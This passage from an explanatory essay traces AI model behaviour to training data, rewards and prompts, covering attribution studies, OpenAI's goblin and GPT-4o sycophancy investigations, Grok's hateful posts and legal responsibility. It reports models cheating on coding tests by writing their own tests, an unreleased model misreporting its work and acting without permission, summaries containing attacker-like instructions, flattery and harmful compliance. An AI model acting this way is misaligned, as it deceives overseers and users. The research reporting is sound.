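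Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy, so the contrast with the rejected responses matters. The effect also appeared in Tülu 3 8B. DPO on its original data, which came from many models, slightly lowered its sycophancy. When the researchers replaced the responses in that data with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled its sycophancy.

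Training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to make a model as sycophantic as the released DPO checkpoint. Removing the 60,000 top-ranked pairs left about 200,000, so it could have reduced sycophancy only if the removed pairs taught much more of it than the rest. A second ranking method gave no evidence of such pairs. Models trained on the 25,000 pairs it rated most sycophantic were at most 3 points more sycophantic than models trained on 25,000 random pairs.

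### Scoring examples against a concept

Both of these studies compared training pairs with a direction in the model's activations. Influence functions usually score examples by their effect on one test response, which favors examples that share its incidental words and topics. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine the two approaches by estimating an example's effect on a direction $v$ that represents a concept. With the sign set so that a positive score means another copy of example $z$ would strengthen the concept, the score is

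$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot h(x)\big) \cdot H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation on a test input, $H$ is the Hessian and $L$ is the training loss.

In one test, a model fine-tuned on harmful opinions gave a response that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions identified training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence, using a persona vector for "evil", identified examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

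Simpler methods can work because they approximate this formula. If we replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignore how the activations depend on the weights, we get roughly the projection difference used with persona vectors, $v \cdot [h(y) - h(y')]$, where $y$ is the training response and $y'$ is the model's own response. Leaving out $y'$ gives an even simpler score, $v \cdot h(y)$. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference took 142 and the simplest score took 57.

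The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets, each half harmful and half harmless, then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. On all four, removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced the "evil" trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The simplest score sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples when they were math solutions with mistakes, which have little in common with evil behavior on the surface. In its summary of *Concept Influence*, FAR.AI therefore recommends gradient-based methods when the training data and the behavior are very different, and the methods that need less compute when they are closely related.

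In a test on OASST1, a set of conversations written by people, the simplest way of scoring examples did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the method rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Both evil scores are very low, so the more informative result is that adding the other 95% of the data didn't improve the instruction-following score.

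### When every example is bad

Separating bad examples from good ones is easier than finding which bad examples matter most. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied this with emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and used influence scores to choose which fifth of them to remove. They retrained the model 12 times for each removal, with different random seeds.

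| Examples removed | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The ranking is therefore informative, but removing the top fifth of examples prevented only about a ninth of the misaligned responses. The bad examples were largely interchangeable. A random 5% of them, about 295 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than the full dataset did. When the 5% was chosen by influence, the rate of misaligned responses ranged from about 20% with the least influential examples to 60% with the most influential.

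Paulo and colleagues couldn't find out what makes an example influential. Examples with more confident or more clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but choosing examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. The rankings also differed between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, while correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other subjects. An investigator should therefore compute the scores on the model in question, even if another model is cheaper to use.

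### Broad habits of an assistant

In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee studied seven broad habits of Olmo 3's reasoning model, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid. To reduce the compute needed for retraining, they trained a small set of added weights on 25,000 SFT examples, starting from the checkpoint after midtraining. They ranked the examples with four kinds of methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained on the rest.

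For most habits, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing the same number of random ones. For example, removing the top-ranked 10% didn't reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word like "feelings" or "concern".

The same methods worked when the cause was known. Rosser and Lee made a model misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

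| Ranking method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on examples of the behavior | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but the resulting model was more misaligned. Testing how well a method works therefore requires retraining the model, not just counting the bad examples the method finds.

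Since the methods could find a known cause, Rosser and Lee suspect that the broad habits don't have a small set of causes in the SFT data. Training on coding problems alone produced every habit except refusal, at least to some degree. They think the midtrained model could already act as an assistant with most of these habits, and that almost any assistant-like training brings them out together. For most of the habits, starting the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," closed the whole gap between it and the fine-tuned model.

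By contrast, removing the top-ranked examples reduced refusal more than random removal did, and adding such examples to the coding data brought refusal back. SFT seemed to have taught the model to validate feelings, but removing examples still didn't work for that behavior.

One reader objected that Olmo 3's midtraining data already resembles its SFT data, so removing examples from SFT alone leaves similar ones in place. Rosser and Lee had repeated part of the experiment from a checkpoint before midtraining, and removing examples was somewhat more effective there, which supports the objection. Another reader questioned Rosser and Lee's finding that the model used bold just as often after they stripped bold markers from training examples. In this reader's quick replication, stripping the markers from the right examples did reduce its use of bold. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the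 midtrained model's responses, compared with Rosser and Lee's 29%, perhaps because the questions differed.

The small training run is another limitation. Only 49% of the trained model's responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98% for the released model. One model retrained with examples removed had barely learned to act as an assistant. It scored like the midtrained model on every habit, so its fewer references to ethical theories can't be attributed to the removed examples.

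Removing whole examples may also be too crude. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from unrelated data. For example, it can come to prefer an animal after training on lists of numbers written by a model with that preference. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that attribution doesn't reliably prevent this, but that removing selected tokens works much better than removing whole examples. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model's internal features to find which concepts a preference dataset rewards before anyone trains on it.

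### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a response that changes the weights also changes the responses the model later generates and learns from. *RL-IF* (2026) follows both effects through training, while most attribution methods assume the training data is fixed. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution to filter responses during RL so that the model learns better, rather than to trace a particular behavior.

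*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution methods can find responses that are known to have taught a behavior. The experiment used Qwen 2.5 1.5B and BehaviorTrace, Nautiyal's software for such tests. Nautiyal first briefly fine-tuned the model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Then, in the first 200 of 1,000 RL steps, some responses containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus reward. The attribution methods had to find the responses that earned the bonus.

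In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the bonus responses and retraining had lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing an equal number of random responses had not changed the rate, so the behavior had a specific cause to find.

About 9% of the responses had earned the bonus. Nautiyal took the same number of responses from the top of the ranking and counted how many of them had earned it.

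| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Best method aimed at the behavior | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |

The attribution methods' results are less impressive when compared with those of gradient size, which contains no information about the behavior and still did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. Groups of responses with equal rewards contribute nothing to an RL update, and the bonus made rewards unequal, so steps with bonuses tended to have large gradients. Within the early steps that changed the model, every method was within about 3 points of chance. The methods identified the steps in which the model learned something, but not which responses taught it "QZXBT".

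That test gave all the responses in a step the same gradient, so no method could have told them apart. Nautiyal also computed a separate gradient for each response and compared responses to the same prompt. At that point in training, most of the model's responses contained "QZXBT", so any response without it was unusual. A simple measure of each response's probability under the model identified those with "QZXBT" at least as well as the gradients did. The table gives the results after correcting for this, as the probability that a response with the word ranks above one without it.

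| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Chance is 0.5, so direction looked useless in the first run but useful in the second, and someone who had done only one run wouldn't have seen the disagreement. Just drawing new samples from the second run's checkpoint lowered its figure for direction from 0.62 to 0.53. Nautiyal had to use new samples throughout this analysis because the training logs didn't include the text of the original responses.

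The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens pointed partly in the expected direction in all three runs, but the gradient of the whole response gave no reliable signal. This fits the finding on subliminal learning that tokens are a better unit of analysis than whole examples. However, the experiment used one small model and a behavior marked by an unmistakable word, and a habit like sycophancy has no such token to look for.

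An investigator can also examine the reward by scoring pairs of responses that differ mainly in the behavior and checking whether the responses with the behavior score higher. The next section covers OpenAI's audit of its own rewards. But the reward is only part of the cause. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that RL succeeds only if the base model already gives the desired behavior enough probability, and that the effect of spurious rewards depends on which prompts the developer trains on. The same faulty reward could therefore produce a bad habit in one model and have little effect in another.

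### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

A developer can do more than delete the examples that a method ranks highest. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* studied how models learn to decline questions that have no answer. For each of four models, it used influence functions to select 2.5% of the SFT examples. One influential example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The paper tried deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight in training, and rewriting their responses while keeping the prompts.

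Deleting or doubling the examples had small, unstable effects that were sometimes the opposite of what was expected. Rewriting the responses as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as answers made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

They found a similar pattern with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. These are its scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which the unmodified model scored 84.1%. The first column is for examples that influence functions had identified as strengthening refusal.

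| Change | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Double the weight | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| Rewrite to refuse | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| Rewrite to comply | 41.6% | 63.1% |

Deleting the influential examples lowered the score by less than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight also lowered the score, when it should have raised it. Rewriting them to comply had a huge effect, but rewriting random ones had about half as much, and on another safety test the two effects were almost equal. The ranking helped, but much of the change came from the new responses. Models trained on examples rewritten to refuse also did worse on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, with the score falling from 51.6% to 25.2%.

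Deleting the original examples comes closest, of these changes, to measuring what they contributed. Rewriting them measures what the model would have learned from different responses to the same prompts, so it may fix a fault without showing what caused it.

### When a few examples are responsible

Before ranking examples, an investigator can retrain on random fractions of the data to check whether a few examples or many cause the behavior. If a random sample of $m$ examples out of $N$ is enough to produce the whole behavior, removing fewer than $N - m$ is unlikely to weaken it, unless some examples matter much more than others. $N - m$ is about 185,000 of the 260,000 pairs for sycophancy in Olmo 3, and about 95% of the examples for the bad career advice.

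A behavior is easiest to trace to a limited set of examples when those examples openly show it and the rest of the data doesn't teach it. This was true of the pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and of refusal in Rosser and Lee's experiment. Even then the set may be large, since 30,000 pairs accounted for only 63% of the harmful compliance. Nautiyal's experiment shows that attribution methods can also miss a specific cause when one exists.

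A behavior is spread across many examples when the examples are interchangeable, as with bad advice, or when the behavior comes from something they all share, such as the models that wrote them. In these cases the investigator should test larger units than single examples. Removing a random half of the mixed financial data left most of the misalignment in place, but removing all the risky advice eliminated it. For sycophancy, the useful experiment was to change the pair of teacher models and keep the same prompts. If the model already had the behavior before fine-tuning, as is probably true of many assistant habits, the investigator should look in the midtraining data.

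## Investigations that companies have published

OpenAI and xAI have published accounts of how they traced three faults in their chatbots. Both companies could examine real conversations and test the released model with its full prompt, and OpenAI could also examine its training rewards. But they published only summaries of their evidence, so outsiders can't repeat most of the tests.

### OpenAI's goblins

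In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company looked for the cause. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked that the check include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

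The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This option added a system prompt that began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Compared with all other responses, the number of mentions per response was

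$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

times as high. This is a correlation. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more about fantasy games, so the prompt may not account for the whole factor of 78.

OpenAI suspected that training the model to adopt personalities had made the habit stronger. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning (RL) that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style gave the creature responses higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring creatures, and a neutral reward would do at least that well only about 1.3% of the time. (The true probability is somewhat higher, because OpenAI found this reward by looking through several.)

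The reward may not have favored the words themselves, though. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in otherwise identical responses and scoring them again, but it doesn't report doing so.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain why goblins also appeared without the prompt. OpenAI therefore sampled responses with and without the prompt throughout training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both sets of responses. If the rate with the prompt went from 1% to 4%, for example, the rate without it might have gone from 0.02% to 0.08%. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This is plausible, but anything else in training that favored creatures both with and without the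 prompt would have produced the same pattern.

OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's responses, some of those responses became examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and training on those examples reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search shows that the model trained on such text, but OpenAI doesn't say in the post how much the text contributed to the habit.

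As a test, OpenAI could have repeated the training once without the Nerdy reward, once without the reused responses, and once with neither, keeping everything else the same. The post reports none of these runs.

### A smaller version of the experiment

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same habit in small open models. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary requests paired with responses that all mentioned a goblin. When they trained with the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, goblin mentions were 61.9 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. They also tested what happens when a model has already learned the habit without a system prompt, averaging the results over three training prompts.

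| Goblin training | Mentions with the chosen prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With the chosen prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with the chosen prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

After training with the chosen prompt alone, the model showed the habit almost only under that prompt. After the earlier training, the same examples raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This makes OpenAI's feedback-loop explanation more believable, since reused responses could have brought the habit into training that didn't include the Nerdy prompt.

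But this was SFT, and RL may spread a habit without any reused data. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used RL and a system prompt describing an expert Python programmer to train a model on coding problems that it could cheat on by writing its own test. The model cheated 49.8% of the time with that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating. The cheating may have spread simply because acting as an expert programmer is closer to the model's ordinary behavior than acting as a nerdy mentor is. In Zhao and colleagues' SFT experiments, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt produced activations similar to those with no system prompt.

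### Grok's offensive posts

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X, and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, an update late on July 7 had added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours. The company ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and blamed three of the instructions:

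- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should "Reply to the post just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI's explanation is that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hate speech already in a thread.

Ablation is better evidence than anything in the goblin post because it changes the suspected cause without changing the weights. The timing also fits. However, the statement includes no rates or sample sizes, and it leaves unclear whether any one line was enough to produce the posts or the lines worked only in combination.

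There was another suspicious line. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend, before the update, xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI deleted the line after the offensive posts but didn't list it among the causes in its statement. If the line was in the prompt throughout the ablations, it could have contributed to every result. To find out, xAI would have needed to test the outdated instructions with and without it.

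The prompt alone can't explain why the posts were antisemitic, since none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Other users' posts supplied some of the content, but Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that Grok sometimes referred to Nazis unprompted. The model must have learned such language in training. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, told Engadget that a model can imitate hateful text it saw in pretraining. He thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than the "politically incorrect" line, but he said this before xAI described the July 7 update.

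Fine-tuning may also have mattered. A Business Insider investigation, cited by CBS News, found that xAI had told the people reviewing Grok's responses to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Elon Musk attributed the behavior to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts", a tendency that fine-tuning could have strengthened or weakened.

xAI describes the fault as independent of the underlying language model. That is a fair description of what changed on July 7, if the weights stayed the same. It doesn't show that another model would have responded in the same way. xAI could have given the same instructions and threads to other models, or to earlier checkpoints of Grok, but its statement doesn't mention such a test.

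A week later, the posts caused a new problem through the prompt. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, Grok 4 searched the web when users asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. Grok's old responses had come back as search results, whereas OpenAI's goblins may have come back as training data.

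### GPT-4o's flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Outsiders first suspected that the system prompt was the cause. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the prompt and compared it with the version in use after the fix. The earlier prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe", while the later one warned against flattery.

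OpenAI confirmed that the line wasn't the cause. Willison (2025) then added a correction, and notes that other observers had seen the line in the prompt long before the update. The suspicion was still reasonable, and the line closely resembles the instruction to reflect a post's tone that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior. Only an ablation on the model in question can test a cause suggested by reading its prompt.

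OpenAI instead blamed changes in training. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

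A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering one 2 points ahead. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the candid response wins by

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4.$$

If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the difference becomes $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, and RL starts to reinforce flattery, even though neither reward's scores have changed.

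The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and found each one beneficial, but its "early assessment" was that they may have caused the flattery in combination. Separate tests can't detect an effect that appears only when changes are combined. Testing every combination of just the three changes OpenAI names would take eight versions of the model, which the company doesn't report training. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some conversations, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

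OpenAI had not caught the problem in its tests before release. It had no launch test for sycophancy, and its trial with a small group of users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so flattery could have improved the results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because users in the trial liked it.

Restoring the previous version stopped the update's behavior. This is evidence that the new weights caused it, though OpenAI had also edited the system prompt by then. The rollback can't show which part of the training was responsible, because it undid all of the changes at once.

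### Matching the repair to the cause

In all three cases, the companies edited a prompt. xAI deleted the instructions that it believed had caused Grok's posts, while OpenAI added instructions to counteract behaviors already in the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5.

| Repair | Where the companies used it | When it takes effect | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | Grok, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 in Codex | Within hours | Everything in the weights |
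| Restore an older model | GPT-4o | In about a day | The older model's own faults |
| Change the reward | Goblins | In the next model trained | Habits that existing models have learned |
| Filter the training data | Goblins | In the next model trained | Anything the examples teach without the filtered words |

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users' rate of goblin mentions had fallen to everyone else's, total mentions would have dropped by about two-thirds. The company also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigation found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, so removing the original prompt was no longer enough to stop the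 behavior.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in Codex an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like the goblin references. The command restores the habit because the instruction suppresses it without changing the model's weights.

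Such instructions may not suppress a habit completely. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, it accepted all of them in a test with no system prompt. With a system prompt that required it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none.

By contrast, deleting the three instructions from Grok's prompt removed the trigger for the posts, but the model could presumably still write them if another prompt encouraged it. xAI also announced that it would block hate speech before Grok posted it, which would help whether the behavior came from the prompt, pretraining or fine-tuning.

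Changing the reward and filtering the data both address the reported source of the goblins. But filtering by word may not remove the habit completely, because responses from a model with the habit might pass some of it on through subliminal learning even if they don't contain the word. OpenAI also made both changes together, so a later model without goblins wouldn't show which one had worked.

A company that wanted to keep a nerdy personality could try to confine the habit to that personality. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for any change in the model's responses when there is no system prompt. They tested it on goblin training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which normally spreads the habit widely to other prompts. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut the average rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from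 56.0% to 61.0%.

OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the old model on Monday. The prompt wasn't the cause, but the edit was a sensible stopgap because the speed of a repair matters as well as its accuracy. The edit's success doesn't show that the prompt caused the flattery, since an instruction against flattery can reduce it whatever its source.

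After that episode, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the company canceled the model's release in September 2026. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

That month the company also began to publish reports of misbehavior that it had not yet fully explained or fixed. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes one of the first, about an unreleased model that summarized its progress during long tasks so that it could continue from the summary. In 27 cases during training, the summary contained instructions that worked like an attacker's hidden commands. Removing the summary and rerunning the model would show that the summary was the immediate cause of what the model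 did next. But the model had written the summary itself, so an investigator would still have to find out which part of training had taught it to write such instructions.

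## What a causal finding says about responsibility

When Grok praised Hitler, xAI had both trained the model and written its system prompt, so blaming the prompt instead of the weights didn't shift the blame to another company. Often, though, different companies control different causes. A law firm's assistant might run on a model that one company pretrained and another fine-tuned, with a system prompt written by a third.

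| Party | What it controls | What it usually can't change |
|---|---|---|
| User | The question and any attached documents | The system prompt and the weights |
| Deployer (the company running the service) | The system prompt, search tools, filters and choice of model | The weights |
| Fine-tuner | The examples and rewards in its own stage | What earlier stages taught the model |
| Developer | The pretraining data, most post-training and the tests before release | How others prompt or fine-tune the model later |
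| Data owner | What its documents contain, and sometimes permission to use them | How the developer selects and trains on them |

Someone can help cause a model's behavior without being responsible for it. Suppose stories about evil AI contributed to Claude's blackmail. The novelists who wrote them had no control over how Anthropic trained Claude, couldn't have foreseen the result, and had no duty to write different stories. Courts often consider control, foresight and duty as well as causation, but ablation and retraining tests provide evidence mainly about causation.

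### Degrees of responsibility

The simplest test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use an election with 11 voters to show where this test fails. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is a cause, because the winner would have lost if any one of them had switched. If the vote is 11 to 0, switching one vote would not change the winner, so by this test no voter caused the victory.

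Their own definition also considers what would have happened if other things had been different. The degree of responsibility of $A$ for an outcome is

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on $A$. If $A$ isn't a cause, its degree is 0. In the 6–5 vote, the result already depends on each supporter, so $N$ is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people have to switch before one more vote decides the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

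These degrees of responsibility aren't shares of a whole, since they don't have to add up to 1. The six supporters' degrees add up to 6, and the eleven voters' to about 1.8. Halpern points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that they don't behave like probabilities either.

For language models, the definition is most useful when causes are redundant. Suppose the legal assistant invents a case in a single response, and we know how every change to the prompt or training would have affected that response. If the response needed both the demand for precedents and the fine-tuning, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the prompt makes the demand in two sentences and either is enough, removing either one alone has no effect in a leave-one-out test, but each sentence has a degree of 1/2.

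If any one of 50 training documents was enough to teach a model a false claim, each document has a degree of responsibility of 1/50. Someone who wrote one of them could fairly argue that leaving it out wouldn't have prevented the model's response. The developer who selected all 50 couldn't argue this, because leaving them all out would have prevented it.

The definition also covers causes that have a backup. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so by the simple test her throw wasn't a cause. Their definition gives Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. A retrieved document is in Suzy's position when the model takes a fact from it but could have recalled that fact without it.

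But Billy gets 0 only if the description of events includes whose rock hit the bottle. If it includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, both children count as causes. An investigator would likewise need to know which source the model used.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, because people act without knowing all the facts. It is the degree of responsibility that a person should expect to have, given what they know before acting:

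$$\text{blame} = \sum_s P(s)\, r(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability the person gives to situation $s$, and $r(s)$ is their degree of responsibility in that situation. Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

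They add that in legal arguments, what a person should have known may matter more than what the person did know. Suppose a deployer adds the demand for precedents to the prompt, thinking there is a 10% chance that this will make the assistant invent cases. The deployer's blame is 0.1. If an ordinary test before launch would have revealed the problem, we could instead use the probability the deployer would have assigned after that test, and the blame would be close to 1.

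Neither number is enough to determine who is morally responsible, because both leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had. They are also hard to calculate for a real model. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly applied such definitions to small problems with a short list of possible outcomes, like the two rock throwers. Their AA-Score works on a whole training run, but they use "accountability" to mean only a stage's causal effect, which doesn't include what anyone knew or should have done.

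### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025, Munich Regional Court I held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics, and that OpenAI, rather than the chatbot's users, was responsible for the copies in the models and in the responses.

The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes how GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the chorus of a song was, and then requested the first and second verses. The chatbot didn't search the web, and both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. The responses weren't perfect copies. For the song "36 Grad", the chatbot reproduced the 25-word chorus exactly and then invented a first verse.

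According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), OpenAI argued that its models store patterns learned from the entire training dataset, not particular texts. It also argued that only the user makes the copy, because the prompt starts the process and largely determines the content of the response.

OpenAI submitted a riddle as an example of how a user can provoke a response. It had 13 questions, each with a one-word answer. The answer to one was the result of 6 times 6, and the answer to another was "Neuer", the surname of Germany's goalkeeper in the 2014 World Cup final and also a form of the German word for "new". Together, the answers formed fragments of two of the songs.

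The court accepted that users can provoke responses but thought the riddle supported GEMA's case. The riddle had to steer the model to each word, while GEMA's questions supplied little more than a title. The court also found the lyrics too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance.

This causal inference is reasonable because, without a web search or the lyrics in the prompt, the weights are the only plausible source of a long passage that matches word for word. The reasoning resembles the compression test for memorization. In German, the chorus of "36 Grad" has 25 words and the question about it has 7, a ratio of about 3.6 in words rather than tokens.

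Some of the evidence came from custom versions of the chatbot that had been told they were experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them completely. This instruction makes the prompt longer than the chorus, so the ratio would fall below 1, even though the instruction contains nothing from the song.

The court assigned responsibility mainly according to who had control. OpenAI had designed the models, selected the training data and run the training. Users only triggered the copying, though the court said that control could pass to a user who provoked the output.

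Foresight mattered for damages because they required fault. The court found OpenAI at least negligent, because it had known since 2021 that its models could memorize training text. That year, researchers, including one who worked at OpenAI, published a study in which they extracted text from GPT-2 and confirmed with OpenAI that it was in the training data.

TechnoLlama, a blog on technology law, found parts of the ruling's reasoning helpful and others unconvincing. One difficulty is distinguishing simple prompts from provoked ones. A plain request and a 13-question riddle are easy cases, but the court didn't have to decide how to classify a prompt that gives half a verse and asks for the rest.

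OpenAI may also find it difficult to comply. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that training data is hard to remove from a model, and suggests filters, licenses or retraining. A filter could block the lyrics in responses but would leave them in the weights, where the order also prohibits copies. OpenAI told the court that training a new model takes six months. The court refused extra time because more than a year had passed since GEMA's warning letter.

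OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the ruling isn't final.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court of England and Wales came to a different conclusion about whether a model contains copies. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, whose image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on datasets that included Getty's pictures.

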